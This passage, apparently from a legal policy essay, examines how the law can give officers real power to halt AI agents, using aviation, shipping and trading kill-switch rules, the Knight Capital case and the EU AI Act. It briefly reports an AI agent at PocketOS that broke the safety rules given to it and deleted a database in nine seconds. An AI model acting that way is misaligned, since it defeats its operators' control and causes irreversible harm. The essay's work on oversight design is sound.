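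The best reply is that an officer who can't supervise an agent can still decide what to use it for. Suppose that no control exists, and that the officer can avoid the 2% annual chance of disaster only by taking the agents off payments, again at a cost of $50,000 in bonus. If a disaster would bring an 80% chance of losing $5 million, taking them off saves the officer an expected 0.02 × 0.80 × $5,000,000, or $80,000 a year. That is more than the lost bonus, so the officer would do it. This works only under strict liability, because a fault-based rule would excuse an officer who reasonably chose to use the agents.

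## Rules that require the power to intervene, not only a person to blame

An officer who fears a penalty may still not demand a way to stop the AI agents. Lawmakers can require that power directly instead of relying on the officer's fear. Such rules already cover airlines, ships and share trading, and the EU has passed one for AI. Some define an office by the powers its holder must have. Others require a firm to have a technical means of stopping its systems, or require the person overseeing a system to have the competence and authority to do so.

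### Offices defined by their powers

The federal regulation *Safety Management Systems* (eCFR, 2015) requires every US airline to have an "accountable executive". This person must have final authority over the airline's operations, control the money and staff those operations require, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. Charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers must comply by May 2027.

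Someone without these powers doesn't qualify for the post. By contrast, UK senior managers file a statement of their responsibilities, and the change announced in Argentina in August 2026 would require a qualified person without specifying that person's powers. If the aviation rule applied to the retail chain, the head of operations could not be its accountable executive while IT set the agents' limits and the finance director decided whether to buy a stop function. The chain would have to give the head of operations those powers or name someone who already had them, probably the chief executive.

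The regulation also requires a company to look for hazards before it introduces or changes a system, and to warn outside businesses that could fix them. A firm that rents its AI agents could do the same by assessing each model update before using it and telling the developer about mistakes.

The Federal Aviation Administration checks safety management during its routine oversight of airlines and can demand any data needed to show compliance. It has a harder time checking whether the executive really controls the money. An organisation chart may show a large budget while the board insists on approving every purchase above $10,000. The rule also doesn't require a stop function. This matters less in aviation, where each aircraft has pilots who can act within seconds, than it would for an AI purchasing agent, which has no human operator.

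Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a ship's master has overriding authority to take any decision the master considers necessary to protect life or the marine environment, and neither the owner nor anyone else may prevent it. A master can refuse to sail into a storm even if the delay costs the owner a lot of money, although an owner who resents the decision may find a pretext for not hiring that master again.

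In May 2026 the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which keeps a human master for every ship steered by software. The master may work from a control centre on land unless there are people on board, and should have "the means to intervene when necessary".

Under the Code, the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to take effect immediately. Independence is just as important for AI agents. At PocketOS, the safety rules were only instructions to the agent, and the agent broke them.

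The navigation software also cannot use a voyage plan until the master has approved it. If a control centre approved to run one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may have to reconsider that approval. By the same logic, a firm that doubled the number of AI agents under one officer would need to reassess whether the officer could handle them all.

The ship's flag state, or an organisation it recognises, tests the autonomous functions before the ship enters service and surveys them every year and after major software changes. The safety certificate lapses if the ship misses a survey. These checks could still overlook what da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls a "capability gap", in which the master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. A slow satellite link could create such a gap,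 since the master's command might arrive too late to prevent a collision.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and leaves liability to other laws. The IMO expects a mandatory version to take effect in January 2032. Da Luz wants the trial period before then to include attempted overrides under time pressure, because regulators may learn more from failed interventions than from uneventful voyages.

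### Rules that require a way to stop

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allows firms to use several switches and procedures instead of one physical button, provided that a single decision can withdraw every order at once.

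The kill functionality cannot reverse a completed trade, so other parts of the regulation are meant to catch mistakes earlier. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If nobody acts, the algorithm therefore stays off instead of continuing to trade, as it usually would.

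The firm must assess its own systems every year, test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months, and have senior management approve the report. It must also test its shutdown arrangements. But the stress tests must not disturb live trading, so a good result may show only that the controls work in a copy of the system. National regulators supervise the firms, and ESMA (2026) acknowledges that their practices have diverged in areas including testing, governance and bought-in software.

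The US equivalent is the market access rule, published in the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset limits. Brokers largely choose their own controls. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, mentions kill switches as one option. Every year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has reviewed them.

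### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, less than five months after its chief executive signed the annual certificate, its order router began trading out of control. The Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

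| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function |
| 27 July 2012 | Knight began installing new code in stages, and a technician missed one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began emailing staff about a Power Peg error, sending 97 messages before trading opened |
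| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
| About 45 minutes later | Knight stopped the orders |

The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that signal started the old function, which no longer tracked whether an order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it.

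Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. The account accumulating the shares also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell what was causing the problem.

The router kept trading while Knight's staff looked for the cause. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight presumably had the legal right and the physical means to cut its own connection, but it had not decided in advance who would do so or when.

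An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone understanding the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The SEC also thought a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the episode.

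The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. He did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and all believed that Knight was complying.

Correct wording would have made little difference. Compliance staff had listed Knight's existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

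Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). That was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes, and it named only the company. The case is strong evidence that an officer can sincerely certify controls that do not exist. It is weaker evidence against requiring controls, since Knight had broken the rule. However, the rule relied heavily on Knight to discover its own violation.

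### Competence and authority under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or dismiss, or who is creditworthy. The developer must design the system so that a human can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias and interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

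Article 26 requires the business that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The business must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights.

This division of labour suits firms that rent their AI, because the developer has to build a way to stop it and the business has to give someone the authority to do so. The EU's trading rules instead hold the trading firm responsible even for software it buys. But the retail chain's purchasing agents would probably not count as high-risk, since ordering too many candles does not threaten anyone's rights. An agent that recommended dismissing a shop worker, as Luna did in San Francisco, would probably count as high-risk if the shop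 were in Europe.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even on the original timetable, authorities would have had only four months to enforce the two articles by December 2026, so there is hardly any record of how well they work.

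For most high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance before they sell the system. National authorities can investigate afterwards and fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Inspectors can easily check that someone has a training certificate, but it is much harder for them to tell whether that person could halt a lending system on a busy afternoon.

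The Act also leaves "authority" undefined. It could mean the right to reject one recommendation or the right to shut down the whole system. A lender might give a junior clerk only the first right and believe it had complied. The clerk would have some power over the AI but no say in whether the lender used it. Under a law on named officers, the person held liable would be an executive who might not know how to stop the system. Someone has to connect the two roles, for example by requiring the clerk to report to the executive and giving both the right to halt the system.

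The table compares these rules using the five tests of real authority.

| Test | Accountable executive | Master of an autonomous ship | EU trading rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Final authority over operations | Overriding authority on safety | A designated person authorises each launch | "Authority", undefined |
| Information | Regular safety reviews | Access to alerts at all times | Alerts within five seconds | Training, and output the overseer can interpret |
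| Technical means | No stop required | Independent override | Power to cancel all open orders | Stop procedure |
| Time | Emergency plan | "Ample time" to take over | Automatic shut-off | No set standard |
| Freedom from reprisal | Only for staff who report hazards | Nobody may block a safety decision | Some monitors work independently of the trader | "Support", undefined |

### Combining required powers with officer liability

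A law on AI-run operations could name an officer and forbid the firm from starting its agents until that officer had the necessary powers. It would then be fairer to punish the officer for failing to use those powers.

The law could require stop drills on the live system to check that the officer's powers are real. An outside auditor would choose the moment, the named officer would give the order, and the auditor would time how long the last agent took to stop. If halting the agents depends on the developer, the developer would have to take part. The firm would pass if the halt took less time than the agents would need to do serious harm. Ten minutes might be quick enough for ordering inventory but too slow for trading shares.

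Drills need to be frequent. Suppose that a stop control fails one time in ten. A single yearly drill has a 10% chance of exposing the fault, but with monthly drills the chance over a year is:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

As with ships, the firm should also repeat the drill after any major software change. A chain could limit the cost by testing one branch at a quiet hour, but it would learn less about what would happen on the Saturday before Christmas.

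The law could also bar the firm from launching or substantially updating its agents without the officer's consent, much as the EU requires a designated person to authorise a trading algorithm. Officers have the most leverage before launch, when the firm wants the agents but does not yet depend on them. An officer worried about liability could withhold consent until the firm bought a stop function.

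A right for officers to refuse deployment would close a gap in the American responsible corporate officer doctrine. Under that doctrine, a board's written refusal can excuse the officer while the AI agents keep running. An officer with the right to refuse deployment could no longer claim to have been powerless. Officers can use this right only if they know about updates, so the contract with the developer would have to require notice and let the firm keep the old version while the officer decides.

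Few officers will use such a right if they could lose their job for it. European data protection law forbids a company to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, but that officer mainly advises and monitors, and cannot stop anything. An officer in charge of AI agents would need both that protection and the power to stop the agents. If a firm dismissed the officer or cut their pay within a year of a halt or refusal, the law could make the firm prove it had another reason. The firm should still be able to dismiss someone who halts the agents every week without grounds.

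In *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, Kanojia proposes that courts presume directors negligent if an AI agent does something that would have breached a human officer's duties. The directors could rebut the presumption by showing that they had set up proper governance, technical controls, escalation procedures and risk analysis. Kanojia argues that injured people can rarely prove what went wrong inside an opaque system, and that the usual deference to directors' business decisions therefore protects boards that use such systems.

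Directors could probably meet much of this test with documents. Kanojia would require boards to record regular audits of their algorithms and engage with the risks, but TSB had more than 40 consultants' reports before its computer migration failed. A narrower presumption could depend on the drill. The court would presume fault if the firm had no working stop when the harm occurred, unless the defendant showed that a stop would not have helped. PocketOS might succeed with that argument, because its agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

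*Law at the Speed of AI* makes the stronger claim that, under existing law, a responsible director could not authorise an autonomous agent without limiting its authority and having a way to revoke it, because published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable. If courts agree, the presumption would change only who has to prove the point. The paper promotes its own design for registering and revoking agents, but its legal argument does not depend on that design.

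A presumption of this kind gives officers a strong incentive to install a stop. In the earlier example, a control that cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5% cost the officer $50,000 a year in bonus. With a 10% chance of a $5 million sanction after a disaster, it was worth only $7,500 a year to the officer. Now suppose that the presumption raises the chance of sanction to 70%, but only for officers without a working stop. The control then saves:

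(0.02 × 0.70 − 0.005 × 0.10) × $5,000,000 = $67,500 a year

That is $17,500 more than the lost bonus. If the chance of sanction rose to 70% for every officer, the control would be worth only $52,500, because officers who had installed it would still face the higher risk after a disaster.

The presumption of fault should apply only to people who could have provided a stop function. If an officer has no right to refuse deployment and the board won't pay for a stop function, presuming the officer at fault would punish them for the board's decision. In that case, the presumption should fall on the company and the directors.

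Kanojia would also let firms cap their financial exposure in advance, so that liability does not discourage automation. This would make insurance easier to price. But a low cap would weaken the firm's reason to pay for controls, as would putting the agents in a subsidiary with little money.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping the router did not solve Knight's problem, because the broker still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Stopping a system can also cause new harm. A large trading firm that suddenly leaves the market may disturb prices, so the EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down without creating "disorderly trading conditions". If an agent has taken a customer's money but not yet sent the goods, halting it leaves the customer without the money or the goods.

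The IMO's Code deals with this through fallback states. When a ship can no longer operate within its safe limits, it enters a condition its designers have planned and tested, such as slowing down or holding its position. The retail chain could plan a fallback state for its agents. They might repeat last week's orders, keep prices fixed and hold all payments to new suppliers until the head of operations had found the fault.

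A cheap fallback state makes it sensible to intervene on weaker evidence. An officer should stop the agents if the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of stopping. If the threatened harm is £1 million, a full shutdown that costs £300,000 is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 30%. A fallback state that costs £20,000 and prevents the same harm is worthwhile above 2%.

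Fear of personal liability already gives officers a reason to stop the agents too readily, and protecting officers from dismissal would remove one restraint on doing so. Stopping the agents could be dangerous where they do safety work. For example, a bank that switches off its fraud-checking agents after a false alarm may let real fraud through. People can also intervene badly, as Knight's staff did when they removed the code that was working. Practising the response in drills should reduce that risk.

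A stop control also creates a security risk, since a thief with the officer's password could close every branch. Requiring a second person to confirm the stop would make such an attack harder, but it would also slow the officer down and give a colleague a veto. The firm could avoid most of that trade-off by letting one person put the agents into the fallback state and requiring two for a full shutdown.

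Drills, auditors and standby staff would be a heavy burden on a small business. The EU's trading regulation adjusts many of its requirements to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the firm, and a law on AI-run operations could do the same. It could reserve the full set of duties for agents that handle other people's money, make decisions about people's jobs or loans, or take irreversible actions. A shop whose agent only orders candles could manage with a spending cap and an owner who can cancel the agent's password.
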